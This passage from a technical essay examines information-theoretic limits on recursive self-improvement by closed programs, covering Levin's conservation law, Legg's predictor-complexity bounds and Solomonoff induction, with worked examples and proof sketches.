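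Mahoney asked how to express his distinction as a property of Turing machines. In October, Denis replied with a different proposal. He suggested solving a problem by finding the shortest program that fits it, then finding and running an equivalent program that the available resources can support. Self-improvement would mean carrying out these steps with less time and memory, neither of which K measures. The search for the shortest program isn't computable in general, and Denis thought the scheme too general to be useful without an added "context", such as knowledge about which problems actually occur. The proposal doesn't say where the context comes from, which matters a good deal if the program is closed.

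### Two other logarithms

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) also gets a logarithmic result, but one that favors self-improvement. Wang starts with a finite set of programs, each of which can propose others from the set with fixed probabilities. The system holds one program at a time and replaces it with the one it proposes if the new program has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, so lower is better.

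Wang works through an example with four programs. The best one, p_1, has score 0. Program p_2 proposes p_1 three times in four, so on average it takes 4/3 steps to get there. Program p_3 proposes p_1 a quarter of the time and p_2 another quarter, and its other proposals lead to nothing better. Its score E therefore satisfies

E = 1 + ½E + ¼ × 4/3,

which gives E = 8/3. Continuing in this way, from the nearest program to the farthest, gives every program a score.

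In simulations with up to 2^20 programs, the expected number of steps to the best program grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Picking programs at random from the largest set would take about a million tries on average. All 100 runs on a set of that size reached the best program.

These "programs" contain no code, only randomly generated probabilities, and the search's speed comes almost entirely from the scores. Computing the scores requires knowing in advance which program is best, and Wang acknowledges that it takes longer than going through every program to find the best one. The simulation therefore shows how fast a search can be with an almost perfect guide. Wang leaves open the hard problem of how a self-improving program would get such a guide.

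Reddy gives Mahoney's definition and Wang's one after the other, but the two are incompatible. Mahoney requires an endless sequence of improving programs. Wang's finite set of programs can't contain one, because improvement in Mahoney's sense never leads back to an earlier program.

A third logarithm comes from Yudkowsky. In Yampolskiy's account, he considers the possibility that a mind that reinvests its gains in further improvement gets only logarithmic returns, log n + log log n + …. Suppose an investment of a billion units returns log₂ of a billion, which is 29.9. Reinvesting that returns 4.9, and the next three rounds return 2.3, 1.2 and 0.3. By then the total is under 39 and the process has nearly stopped. This matches the flattest of the three trajectories Yudkowsky considers, which he calls a "fizzle".

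Self-improvement would achieve little if returns were like this, but Mahoney's proof does not support that assumption about how much ability a given effort produces. The assumption is easy to confuse with what he proves because log n + log log n + … also appears in coding theory, as an upper bound on K(n) up to a constant. In the prime-finding example, K grows at most logarithmically, while the returns on a better test are enormous.

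### Assuming a supply of novelty

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) connects slow growth in K to a limit on intelligence by adding an assumption. It models open-ended intelligence as a series of formal systems, each of which settles some statement that the previous one could neither prove nor refute. Such a statement can be settled either way, so there are at least two possible successors. With k independent statements, there are 2^k possible successors.

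They then use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that an architecture whose state description, way of changing state and starting point are all fixed cannot generate histories that incorporate "irreducible algorithmic information". A billion yes-or-no choices give 2^1,000,000,000 possible histories, most of which take about a billion bits to describe. But if a fixed program makes the choices by its own rule, then by the chain bound the history takes at most 41 bits more to describe than the program does, plus a constant.

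A system with two options at every step can still have a simple history. If it always answers "yes", for example, its history can be described in one line. The paper therefore separately assumes that successive extensions keep introducing new information rather than relabelling old structure. No closed program can produce the steady stream of incompressible information that the argument then requires, because it can add only a logarithmic amount.

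The bound on fixed architectures is sound, but it rules out open-ended intelligence only if such intelligence needs incompressible novelty, and that assumption is disputed. The chain that prints t + i improves forever without any such novelty. Nobody would call a machine intelligent for settling every question with a coin flip, even though its answers would contain plenty of it.

Hegelich and colleagues recognise that linking a finite number of finite agents doesn't remove the bound, since the group is one larger fixed system. They conclude that extension requires a lasting external memory. But if only the agents write to that memory, the agents and memory together form a fixed system that is still bounded. To avoid the bound, the memory would have to receive data or random bits from outside this system.

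## Levin's law: computation does not create information about something else

A memory that fills with coin flips becomes complex just as fast as one that fills with weather records, but only the weather records help a program forecast the weather. Complexity is therefore the wrong measure for most purposes. Predicting whether a successor will forecast better than its parent requires knowing how much information the successor has about the weather.

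Leonid Levin's law, from *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)* (1974), is roughly that no computation on a string x, with or without coin flips, produces more information about another string y than x already had. This applies to self-improvement more directly than the output bound does, because y can describe whatever the successor is supposed to deal with, such as a coastline, a market or the chemistry of a cell.

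### Twenty hidden coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 20 times, and a closed program, finished before the first flip, has to print the resulting sequence. The program prints one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so its chance of being right is 1 in 1,048,576.

Deduction doesn't improve these odds. The program can prove that ten heads is the most likely total, with a probability of 17.6%. But each particular sequence with ten heads is as likely as twenty heads in a row, so the theorem doesn't help it choose which sequence to print.

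Guessing doesn't help either. If the program flips its own coin 20 times and prints the results, the chance that they all match the paper is still 1 in 1,048,576. On average ten flips will match, but the output doesn't show which ones. The program could also print all 1,048,576 sequences. The list would include the right one, but specifying its position would take 20 bits.

Even if the program improves itself for a billion generations and its last successor is a superb mathematician, that successor has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of printing the right sequence.

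The improvement does help once outside information arrives. Suppose someone who has read the paper will answer yes-or-no questions. A poor program might guess whole sequences one at a time, which would take about 524,000 questions on average. A better program asks about each flip in turn and needs 20. No program can reliably succeed with fewer, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 524,288 sequences. So self-improvement can make a program thousands of times better at using outside information, but it can't replace that information.

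### The law for deterministic programs

Algorithmic mutual information, I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), is the number of bits that a joint description of x and y saves over two separate ones. For example, suppose x is the first 600 of 1,000 coin flips and y is the last 600. Each takes about 600 bits to describe, and the two together take about 1,000, so I(x : y) is about 200 bits, one for each flip that x and y share.

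The measure is symmetric and never exceeds K(x) or K(y) by more than a constant, so a simple program can't have much information about anything. A complex program can have a lot of information about one target and none about another.

Levin's law for deterministic processing is that, for any computable function f that gives an answer on x,

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f) + O(1).

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, Levin (1984) compares this to a criminal investigation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

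The term K(f) is necessary because f may itself contain information about y. A function that ignores its input and prints the contents of the drawer gains 20 bits, but somebody had to put those 20 bits into the function. Levin writes the error term as a constant that depends on f. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) also uses a constant that depends on f for finite strings, and gives K(f) + O(1) for infinite sequences. The proof below gives K(f) + O(1) for finite strings too.

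For a program P that writes a successor Q, the function f is "run this program and print what it prints". That function is the same for every P, so K(f) is just another constant:

I(Q : y) ≤ I(P : y) + O(1).

For a chain of successors, f must also contain the number of generations, and the law becomes

I(P_n : y) ≤ I(P_1 : y) + K(n) + O(1).

After a billion generations, K(n) is at most 41 bits, as in the chain bound, and those bits are normally not about y. A chain that counts upwards passes through every 20-bit number. Someone who has read the paper in the drawer could stop it at the right one, but that person would then have supplied the 20 bits. If the chain stops by its own rule, the K(n) term disappears.

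A seed that contains the right sequence by luck doesn't violate the law, because I(P_1 : y) is already about 20 bits before the program runs. The law limits only what computation adds to that information, however the seed came to have it.

### Why it holds

Anyone who has x can compute f(x). So any description of y that makes use of f(x) turns into a description that makes use of x, once someone adds a program for f:

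K(y | x) ≤ K(y | f(x)) + K(f) + O(1).

In other words, f(x) can't shorten the description of y by more than x does, apart from K(f).

This is almost a proof, but the saving, K(y) − K(y | x), equals I(x : y) only up to a logarithmic error. The identity holds to within a constant if we replace x in the condition with x*, the shortest program for x. The string x* contains slightly more information than x because its length is K(x), which no program can compute from x in general. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out both versions of the identity.

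The error term is logarithmic, and for a program of ten million bits the logarithm is about 23 bits, more than the paper in the drawer contains. Levin complains that in early work in the field, errors that are tiny compared with the complexities can be larger than the mutual information itself.

The exact proof has two steps. Write u for f(x). To describe u, x and y together, start with the shortest program for u, add the extra bits that yield x, and then add the extra bits that yield y:

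K(u, x, y) ≤ K(u) + [K(u, x) − K(u)] + [K(u, y) − K(u)] + O(1).

Rearranging this gives

I(u : y) ≤ I((u, x) : y) + O(1),

so a pair always has at least as much information about y as either of its parts.

The other step compares the pair (u, x) with x alone. Since u is f(x), describing the pair takes at most K(f) more bits than describing x, up to a constant. Describing u, x and y takes at least as many bits as describing x and y, again up to a constant. Putting both into the definition of mutual information gives

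I((u, x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f) + O(1),

and the two inequalities together are the law.

### The law for programs that flip coins

A program with a coin can get lucky, so no absolute limit applies to it. The law instead limits how often it gets lucky. Let x be the program and z the random bits it receives, from any source whose probabilities a program can compute. Then, averaged over z,

average of 2^I((x, z) : y) ≤ 2^(I(x : y) + c),

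where the constant c depends on the source of the random bits but not on x, y or z.

The chance of gaining c + m bits about y is therefore at most 2^−m. More frequent gains of this size would alone push the average above the limit. A gain of 10 bits beyond the constant happens at most once in 1,024 tries, a gain of 20 bits at most about once in a million, and a gain of 100 bits less than once in 10^30. Further computation on x and z doesn't change this, because the deterministic law covers that computation.

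Levin's proof fits in a few lines. Give each string the weight w(x) = 2^−K(x), so that simple strings weigh more, and let φ(z) be the probability of z. Two facts about descriptions are needed, each true up to a constant factor:

- φ(z) ≤ w(z), because an outcome with probability 2^−k has a description of about k bits.
- w(x) w(z) ≤ w(x, z), because a description of x followed by a description of z describes the pair.

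Together they give φ(z) / w(x, z) ≤ 1 / w(x). By the definition of mutual information, 2^I((x, z) : y) is w(x, z, y) / (w(x, z) w(y)). So the average is

Σ φ(z) w(x, z, y) / (w(x, z) w(y)) ≤ Σ w(x, z, y) / (w(x) w(y)),

with both sums over z. Adding up w(x, z, y) over every z gives w(x, y), again up to a constant factor. The right-hand side is then w(x, y) / (w(x) w(y)), which is 2^I(x : y).

Random bits therefore affect the two quantities differently. Suppose a program copies a million coin flips into its successor, and y is a separate set of a million flips. The successor's complexity rises by about a million bits. But describing both sets together takes about two million bits, the same as describing them separately, so the successor's information about y stays near zero.

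Random changes can still help a search, since a program can try many variants and keep those that pass a test. But the test can add information about y only if it already contains some or has access to y. In natural selection the environment is the test and can supply information, which matters when critics cite Levin's law against evolution.

### From Kolmogorov's definition to a full proof

In 1965 Kolmogorov defined the information x has about y as the number of bits that x saves in describing y. Levin recounts two problems with this definition: it wasn't symmetric, and x could have less information about a pair of strings than about one member of the pair. In 1967 Kolmogorov and Levin obtained the first substantial results, showing that the definition agrees with a symmetric one up to a logarithmic error. In a 1974 paper, Levin replaced the old definition with one based on prefix-free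 programs, for which the laws hold to within a constant, and extended the new definition to infinite sequences.

That paper stated the conservation laws without proofs, and the 1984 paper proved both for finite strings. In 2019, Vereshchagin proved the random version for the 1974 definition. He wrote that nobody had published a proof of it before, although proofs of some of the other properties had appeared.

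A program may print forever, so the argument must also cover infinite sequences, which need their own definition of mutual information. The first n symbols of any sequence, even one of all zeros, determine n, so comparing longer and longer beginnings would give two all-zero sequences infinite information about each other. Levin's definition avoids this by subtracting the number of bits needed to specify the pieces. Using this definition, Vereshchagin proves that an infinite sequence printed by a program p has at most K(p) + O(1) bits of information about anything. If a closed seed with a complexity of ten million bits prints forever, its output will never have much more than ten million bits of information about the world.

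Vereshchagin also describes an exception, for programs that run forever but eventually stop printing. His example reads a number n, runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, and prints each result as it arrives. Like the program that searches for an incompressible string, it can't detect when its output is complete. The complete list includes every string of complexity up to n, so the list's complexity is at least about n, although the input had only about log n bits.

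Epstein (2013), in *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*, proves a limit on how much more a self-improving program could gain by this kind of endless waiting. The extra gain is at most the amount of halting information in x and y together, plus a constant. Halting information is knowledge of which programs eventually stop, and no program can compute it for all cases. Epstein calls strings that contain much of it "exotic". Sequences of coin flips are almost never exotic, so waiting forever doesn't help with the drawer either.

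Levin thinks exotic strings don't occur in nature. His "Independence Postulate" is that an object one can point to in the physical world has almost no information about a sequence that only a mathematical definition picks out, beyond what the two descriptions contain. In one of his examples, the object is the library of all mathematical publications and the sequence is the set of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10^10 symbols. He supports the postulate with the conservation laws, since known physical processes seem to combine computation with randomness, but he says the postulate can't be proven. He has also used it to argue that no method, formal or informal, will produce a complete set of axioms for arithmetic.

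### Shannon's version

An older and better-known theorem makes a similar claim about probabilities. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, X, Y and Z are random quantities, and their mutual information is an average over everything that might have happened. The data-processing inequality is that if Z comes from X alone, perhaps with the help of independent coin flips, then

I(Y ; Z) ≤ I(Y ; X).

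There is no additive constant. In the drawer example, Y is the set of flips and X is a seed finished before the flips were made, so I(Y ; X) is exactly zero, and any successor also contains zero information about the flips. A lucky guess doesn't count as information here, because mutual information is an average over all possible sequences, including those for which the same guess would be wrong.

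*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that the inequality is about random variables with a specified joint distribution. A distribution is easy to specify for coin flips, but there is only one Earth with one set of coastlines, and it isn't clear what distribution they came from. Levin's online overview of the field gives Shakespeare's plays as an example of objects whose generating process has no realistic model. His own measure applies to individual strings and doesn't need a distribution.

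The disadvantages of Levin's law are that its constant is unknown and that no program can compute K. In practice, nobody can calculate I(x : y) for a particular AI system and target. The constant could even be larger than 20 bits. In that case, Levin's law wouldn't strictly rule out anything about the drawer, and the conclusion would depend on simple counting or Shannon's inequality. Levin's law becomes informative when the target contains far more bits than the constant.

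### No information ex nihilo

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the law to programs that learn. In the paper's setting, a program r has access to unlimited coin flips and to background data q, which might be a snapshot of the whole internet. From these, r writes a predictor p, which must predict new data x one symbol at a time.

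They score a predictor by its log loss. Each time a symbol appears, the predictor loses log(1/P) bits, where P is the probability it had assigned to that symbol. On 20 coin flips, a predictor that always assigns ½ to heads loses 20 bits. One that assigned ¾ to the correct side every time would lose 8.3 bits.

The benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that combines the forecasts of all possible programs and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Here the programs can also read q. The paper proves that if a predictor p beats the benchmark by b bits on x, then p contains at least about b bits of information about x that are not in q. The benchmark loses about 20 bits on a typical sequence, so the ¾ predictor would need nearly 12 bits of information about the flips.

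Could r write such a predictor? The theorem that the paper calls "No information ex nihilo" limits the chances. Let MI(p : x) be the number of bits by which having p improves the ideal prediction of x for someone who already has q. If r is practically certain not to get stuck before it has finished p, then

log (average of 2^MI(p : x)) ≤ min(length of r, MI(r : x)) + O(1).

So on average, p has no more information about x than r had, and no more than the length of r, apart from a constant. The probability of exceeding this limit by m bits is at most 2^−m, as in Levin's law. The proof uses the fact that a random program starts with r with probability 2^−(length of r), so the ideal mixture already includes everything r might write, with at least that much weight.

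To apply this to self-improvement, let r be a short seed, q its stored data and p its successor. Unless it is lucky, the seed can't write a learner that does much better than the best possible use of the stored data would. The same limit applies to an engineer if her brain also carries out a computation. Ebtekar and colleagues note that she can give an AI all the information she has but can't create more information about the unseen data.

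This strong result concerns an extremely high benchmark. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and every real program falls short of it. A successor could predict far better than its parent while both remained well below the benchmark, and the theorem does not address that difference.

The theorem about beating the benchmark also depends on log loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, every prediction strategy gets every symbol wrong on some sequence. On that sequence, either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" is right at least half the time, though neither rule contains any real information about the sequence. The paper describes such sequences as unlikely to arise naturally and leaves a bound for other scores to future work.

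### Consequences a program has not yet drawn

Suppose a software generator with a 64-bit starting number, rather than a coin, produced the sequence in the drawer. The program has the generator's code and previous 200 outputs, and the paper in the drawer contains the next 20.

A program that only counts heads and tails will do no better than chance. A successor could try all 2^64 starting numbers, find the one that fits the 200 known outputs, and print the next 20 correctly. At a billion tries per second, this would take about 585 years, or seven months on a thousand machines. Levin's law permits this success because the known outputs already contained about 20 bits of information about the next 20, which the parent program had but couldn't use.

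Under the law, x contains any fact that it determines, however much work it takes to extract. Levin acknowledges in his overview that having full information about an object isn't enough to construct it with reasonable effort. The law has no bearing on the value of that effort, measured in computing time.

A target y with a short description never requires much outside information, because I(x : y) can't exceed K(y) by more than a constant. Perfect play at chess, the digits of pi and the list of prime numbers all have short descriptions. A closed program may be very bad at such a task and its successor very good, even though their information about the target differs by no more than a few bits.

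In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a defect in the standard measures. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It trained on no human games, and its rules and learning method are simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large. By Shannon's measure and by Kolmogorov's, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They say this conclusion is "clearly missing the mark", and they raise the same objection about mathematicians who derive new theorems from old axioms.

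Their alternative, "epiplexity", measures what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. It is the number of bits in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among models that run within the time limit. Computation can increase it. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the simulation's rules are short, but an observer who lacks the time to run them step by step does better by learning about the moving shapes that appear. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, so it isn't a measure of capability either.

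Levin's law holds in all these cases, but it doesn't help choose between two programs with the same data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* is sceptical about self-improvement in current language models, but it doesn't base this on conservation of information. It accepts that more computation can improve access to the consequences of fixed data, and calls the law "largely non-discriminating" between methods with the same upper limit.

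Ebtekar and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of progress in the history of AI. They imagine a learner with only the information available in 1960. That learner could in principle have derived some of today's AI code, because researchers wrote it using mathematical reasoning and old datasets. They suggest that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind current language models, though they leave open how much of that design is a historical accident. But no amount of computation would have given the 1960 learner the data from modern telescopes, or knowledge of the unpredictable turns that art and politics have taken since.

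## Why a predictor of every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be complex

Levin's law doesn't limit how well a program learns from outside data, and learning well is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a limit on learning that applies even to programs with unlimited data, time and memory. The limit connects a program's ability to predict sequences to its Kolmogorov complexity.

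### Predictors and learning

Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can print one symbol at a time. For such a sequence ω, K(ω) is again the length of the shortest program that prints it. Given any finite string, even one it will never encounter, a predictor must halt and output a guess at the next symbol.

A predictor p "can learn to predict" a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if it makes only finitely many errors on it. In symbols, there is a number m such that

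p(x₁…x_n) = x_{n+1} for every n ≥ m.

Under this lenient standard, a predictor has learned the sequence even if it makes a trillion errors before getting every later term right, and even if nobody can tell when it has made its last error.

Here K(p) is the complexity of the function p computes, not of p's source text, so the theorem doesn't need a separate step to relate the two.

Every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it. One such predictor counts the symbols seen so far, runs a program for the sequence until it prints the next one, and guesses that symbol. This predictor is at most a constant more complex than the sequence, but it is useless on any other sequence. Learning many sequences with one predictor is harder.

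### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

No predictor learns every computable sequence. To defeat a predictor p, we can build a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it. If this continues forever, p gets every symbol wrong.

Suppose p guesses that the last symbol will repeat, and starts with a guess of 0:

| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
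|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence that defeats the first predictor is 10101…, which is simple. A second predictor, which predicts the opposite of the last symbol, gets this sequence right from the second symbol on. But 11111… defeats the second predictor, and the first predicts it correctly after one error.

A third predictor could count both rules' errors and follow the rule with fewer so far, using the "repeat" rule when they are tied. The construction then produces 1 00 11 00 11…, on which the third predictor is always wrong. Each of the two simple rules also never stops making errors on this sequence and is wrong about half the time.

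The program that prints the defeating sequence consists of p and a loop that inverts its guesses. If c is the length of the loop, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

with the same c for every predictor. So every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself.

A predictor can't avoid this problem by randomizing its guesses. As Legg explains, the program that prints the sequence can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each symbol and print the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

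### The lower bound

Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence ω that does the opposite of its guesses, so K(ω) must be greater than n. But K(ω) is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

By Legg's Theorem 4.3, if the inverting loop takes 500 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 9,999,500 bits. Legg concludes that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors".

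The argument so far allows each predictor to fail on a different sequence, so every sequence might still have a short predictor that learns it. Legg rules this out with a larger version of the third predictor above. This version runs every predictor shorter than n bits and makes the same prediction as the one with the fewest errors so far. In a sequence where every bit is the opposite of what this version predicts, the predictor with the fewest errors makes another error at each step. Since there are finitely many predictors shorter than n bits, all their error counts grow without limit, and none of them learns the sequence.

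To carry out this construction, a program needs the number of predictors shorter than n bits, where a predictor is a program that produces an output for every string. That number takes about n bits to write down, so the sequence has a complexity of at most n + O(log n).

### A predictor that nearly reaches the bound

Legg also constructs a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and has a complexity of at most

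n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) + constant.

For n = 10,000,000 this is about 10,000,048 bits plus the constant, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

The obvious method is to run all programs of up to n bits, discard those whose output contradicts the symbols so far, and predict the next symbol printed by one that remains. But some programs stop printing, and the predictor can't determine whether they are slow or stuck. If it waits for a stuck program, it never gives an answer.

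Legg solves this by building in a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print forever. To guess symbol k + 1, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols, which always happens eventually. It then checks those h programs in a fixed order, finds the first whose output agrees with the k symbols the predictor has seen, and guesses the symbol that program printed next.

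For example, suppose there are only five programs:

- A prints 000000… forever.
- B prints 010101… forever.
- C prints 011011… forever.
- D prints 0100 and gets stuck.
- E prints nothing.

Here h is 3. Suppose the real sequence is B's, and the predictor has seen 010. It waits until three programs have printed four symbols. If D is faster than B, these will be A, C and D. Of the three, only D agrees with 010, so the predictor predicts 0, as D does, which is wrong. From the fifth symbol on, D can no longer be one of the three, so the predictor waits for A, B and C. Only B fits the symbols seen so far, so the predictor makes no more errors.

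Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in h. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 possible programs of up to n bits, so h can have n + 1 binary digits, and the remaining 2 log(n + 1) bits mark where h ends. A predictor with ten million bits of this kind contains a count of the programs that run forever, which it could not have obtained by observing the sequence, but no built-in facts about weather or chemistry.

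### What a closed seed can write

Suppose that a closed seed of complexity k writes a predictor q and halts. By the output bound, the text of q, and therefore the function it computes, has a complexity of at most k plus a constant. If q learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then by Legg's theorem K(q) must be greater than n − c. Together these give

n ≤ k + O(1).

For the predictor at generation g of a chain, the limit is k + K(g) + O(1). A seed of ten million bits that runs for a billion generations can't produce a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000,041 plus a constant. Legg uses the same argument to prove an incompleteness theorem, with a proof-searching program in place of the seed.

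This is the strongest form of the limit on self-improvement because, unlike Mahoney's claim about complexity, it limits what the successor can do.

Even so, a seed can write a successor that is a far more general predictor than itself. Suppose the seed has the number h in a data file but always guesses 0 when asked to predict. It can write a successor that uses h as Legg describes. The successor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, while the seed fails even on a sequence of all 1s. The seed uses no outside data, and the limit still holds because it depends on the seed's complexity rather than how well it predicts.

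### Every sequence, or the ones that occur

The theorem applies only to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, so a simple predictor can still learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's example is a long incompressible string followed by zeros forever. If the string is a million coin flips, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million errors on it and none on the zeros that follow.

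In that example, the sequence becomes simple once the difficult part ends, but a short program can also learn a sequence that never becomes simple. Suppose someone flips a coin a million times and then repeats those million results forever. Any later stretch of a million symbols contains all the flips, so the sequence stays complex. At each step, the program finds the shortest block whose repetition fits everything so far and predicts that the repetition will continue. It does no better than chance during the first million symbols and makes its last error soon after.

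The program learned roughly a million bits from the sequence. Learning programs are useful because they can acquire information this way, so a predictor's own complexity is a poor guide to the complexity of what it can predict. Legg notes that somewhat more sophisticated predictors can learn many subtler patterns that are more complex than themselves.

A successor meant to forecast the weather needs to do well on sequences that the weather produces. The sequence in Legg's proof comes from running a copy of the predictor and inverting its guesses. The weather doesn't do this, but a human or artificial opponent could. In a guessing game against someone with a copy of the predictor and enough computing time, a deterministic predictor would lose every round, while a player who flipped a coin would lose only half on average. The theorem's worst case might therefore come up in games, but the remedy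 there is randomness rather than a more complex predictor.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, the benchmark that Ebtekar and colleagues use, learns every computable sequence, and its definition takes only a few lines. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, defines it by imagining a universal machine that receives coin flips as its program. The probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

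P(x) = Σ 2^−(length of s),

where the sum is over every program s that makes the machine print x, without any bits left over at the end. To predict the next symbol, compare P(x0) with P(x1) and guess the symbol with the larger probability.

If a program of K bits prints the real sequence, this predictor guesses wrong at most K times. That program always contributes at least 2^−K to the total, because its output never contradicts the symbols so far. The predictor guesses the symbol with the larger share of the total, so each wrong guess removes at least half of what remains. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−K, so this can happen at most K times. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, even if the sequence goes on forever.

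Solomonoff's own theorem also covers sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors over the whole sequence is less than about ½ K ln 2, or 0.35 K, where K is the complexity of the source. For a source of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, explain this kind of result by saying that a learner who works alone has a total error no greater than the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth.

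This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because Solomonoff's predictor is not a program. A real program can only approximate P(x), just as it can only approximate K(x), and Legg and colleagues point out that there is no way to know how good its current approximation is. If the program guesses after some computable amount of time, it is a computable predictor, so there is a sequence on which it is always wrong.

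The need to approximate also weakens a common defence of Solomonoff's method. The method's probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that this choice matters less as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply is in tension with the use of computable approximations, because they do not always converge. AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions as well as to predict, is even harder to approximate. According to *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), finite computation can't approximate AIXI at all, although it can approximate agents that do almost as well.

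A closed seed could easily contain the complete definition of Solomonoff's predictor. It would then need no outside help to specify an almost perfect learner, and the data would supply the information about each sequence. The seed can't compute this predictor, but its successors can still find better and faster approximations to it. Legg's theorem doesn't limit how much these approximations help on any particular sequence.

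### Sequences that a program can print within a time limit

The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence, however complex, for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n.

After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and whose first n symbols match the sequence so far. It then predicts the next symbol printed by the first of these programs in a fixed order. The time limit determines how long it waits for a program to print, so it doesn't need h. Once n is large enough, the programs it keeps always include a correct one. Only finitely many programs come before that one in the order, and each of them eventually either is discarded or prints only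 correct symbols.

The limit of 2^n steps excludes nothing that anyone could compute in practice, since it allows about 10^60 steps for the 200th symbol. Legg adds that a faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. He describes the sequences that need long predictors as "practically impossible to compute".

So a short predictor is enough for every sequence that a real computer could produce at length, but only if there is no limit on its running time. After seeing n symbols, it takes about 4^(n+1) steps to guess the next one. That is about four trillion steps after 20 symbols. After 50 symbols it is 5 × 10^30, which would take a machine running at 10^18 steps per second about 160,000 years. If the shortest program for the sequence has 1,000 bits, the predictor can't try that program until it has seen 1,000 symbols, and by then each guess takes a number of steps with 603 digits.

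Legg also remarks that the theorem extends to measures of complexity that take running time into account. This is compatible with the existence of a short predictor for all time-limited sequences, because the sequence that defeats that predictor takes too long to compute to be one of them. Inverting a guess takes almost no time, so the defeating sequence takes only a little longer to compute than the predictor's guesses. Each guess needs about 4^(n+1) steps, which is already over the limit of 2^n.

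If the predictor has to work about as fast as the programs that print the sequences, the sequence that defeats it falls within the complexity limit. The predictor must therefore be about n bits long to learn every sequence that a fast program of up to n bits can print. A short predictor can learn all of these sequences, but only by running slowly.

### Fast predictors and finite tests

If only the predictor has a time limit, even ten million bits are not enough for it to learn all simple sequences. The proof extends the predictor that followed the better of two rules. The extended predictor numbers all programs and, at step n, runs each of the first n for at most 2^n steps. It counts a missed deadline as an error and follows the program with the smallest sum of its number and its errors so far. The sequence that always does the opposite of what this predictor predicts is simple, but no program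 that keeps to the time limit can learn it.

At every step, the program in the lead makes an error and its total rises. If some program made only finitely many errors, its total would stay below some fixed bound, and so would the leader's. But only finitely many programs have numbers below that bound, and each can make only finitely many errors before its total reaches it, so the leader's total can't stay below it. Every program therefore makes infinitely many errors, including every predictor that meets the deadline, however complex it is. The construction doesn't use h or any other long number, so a short program can generate the sequence, though very slowly.

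Any predictor that answers within 2^n steps therefore fails on this one simple sequence. If the sequence has a complexity of 5,000 bits, no predictor that answers within that time can learn every sequence of complexity up to 5,000. This is true whether the predictor is a ten-million-bit program written by a closed seed or one that people built with all the data in the world. Under this time limit, the combined limit on a ten-million-bit seed rules out only what the time limit already rules out.

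A seed can also save its successor time by computing a table of answers in advance, like the table of primes in the earlier example. This gain doesn't count under Legg's standard of learning, because a finite table helps with only finitely many guesses, and the standard allows any finite number of errors. But the gain can still matter in practice, since anyone who uses a predictor will use it only finitely many times.

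For the same reason, the standard does not measure how fast a predictor learns. Legg and colleagues compare a learner that averages over all its hypotheses, weighted by their probability, with one that always follows the single most probable hypothesis. If both start by giving the true hypothesis a probability of 2^−20, total error is guaranteed to stay below about 14 for the averaging learner and about 22 million for the other. Error here is the same kind of squared distance between predicted and true probabilities. The second learner often does much better than its guarantee, but in some cases its error is exponentially larger than the averaging learner's. With deterministic sequences, the standard would count both as having learned even if one made a million times as many errors.

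Legg recognises these problems and suggests restricting the running time of both the sequences and the predictors, and measuring how quickly a predictor learns. Such a theory would be closer to how people usually judge capability. Legg expects the analysis to be much harder and does not attempt it in the paper.

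## Chaitin's theorem and whether a program can prove its successor better

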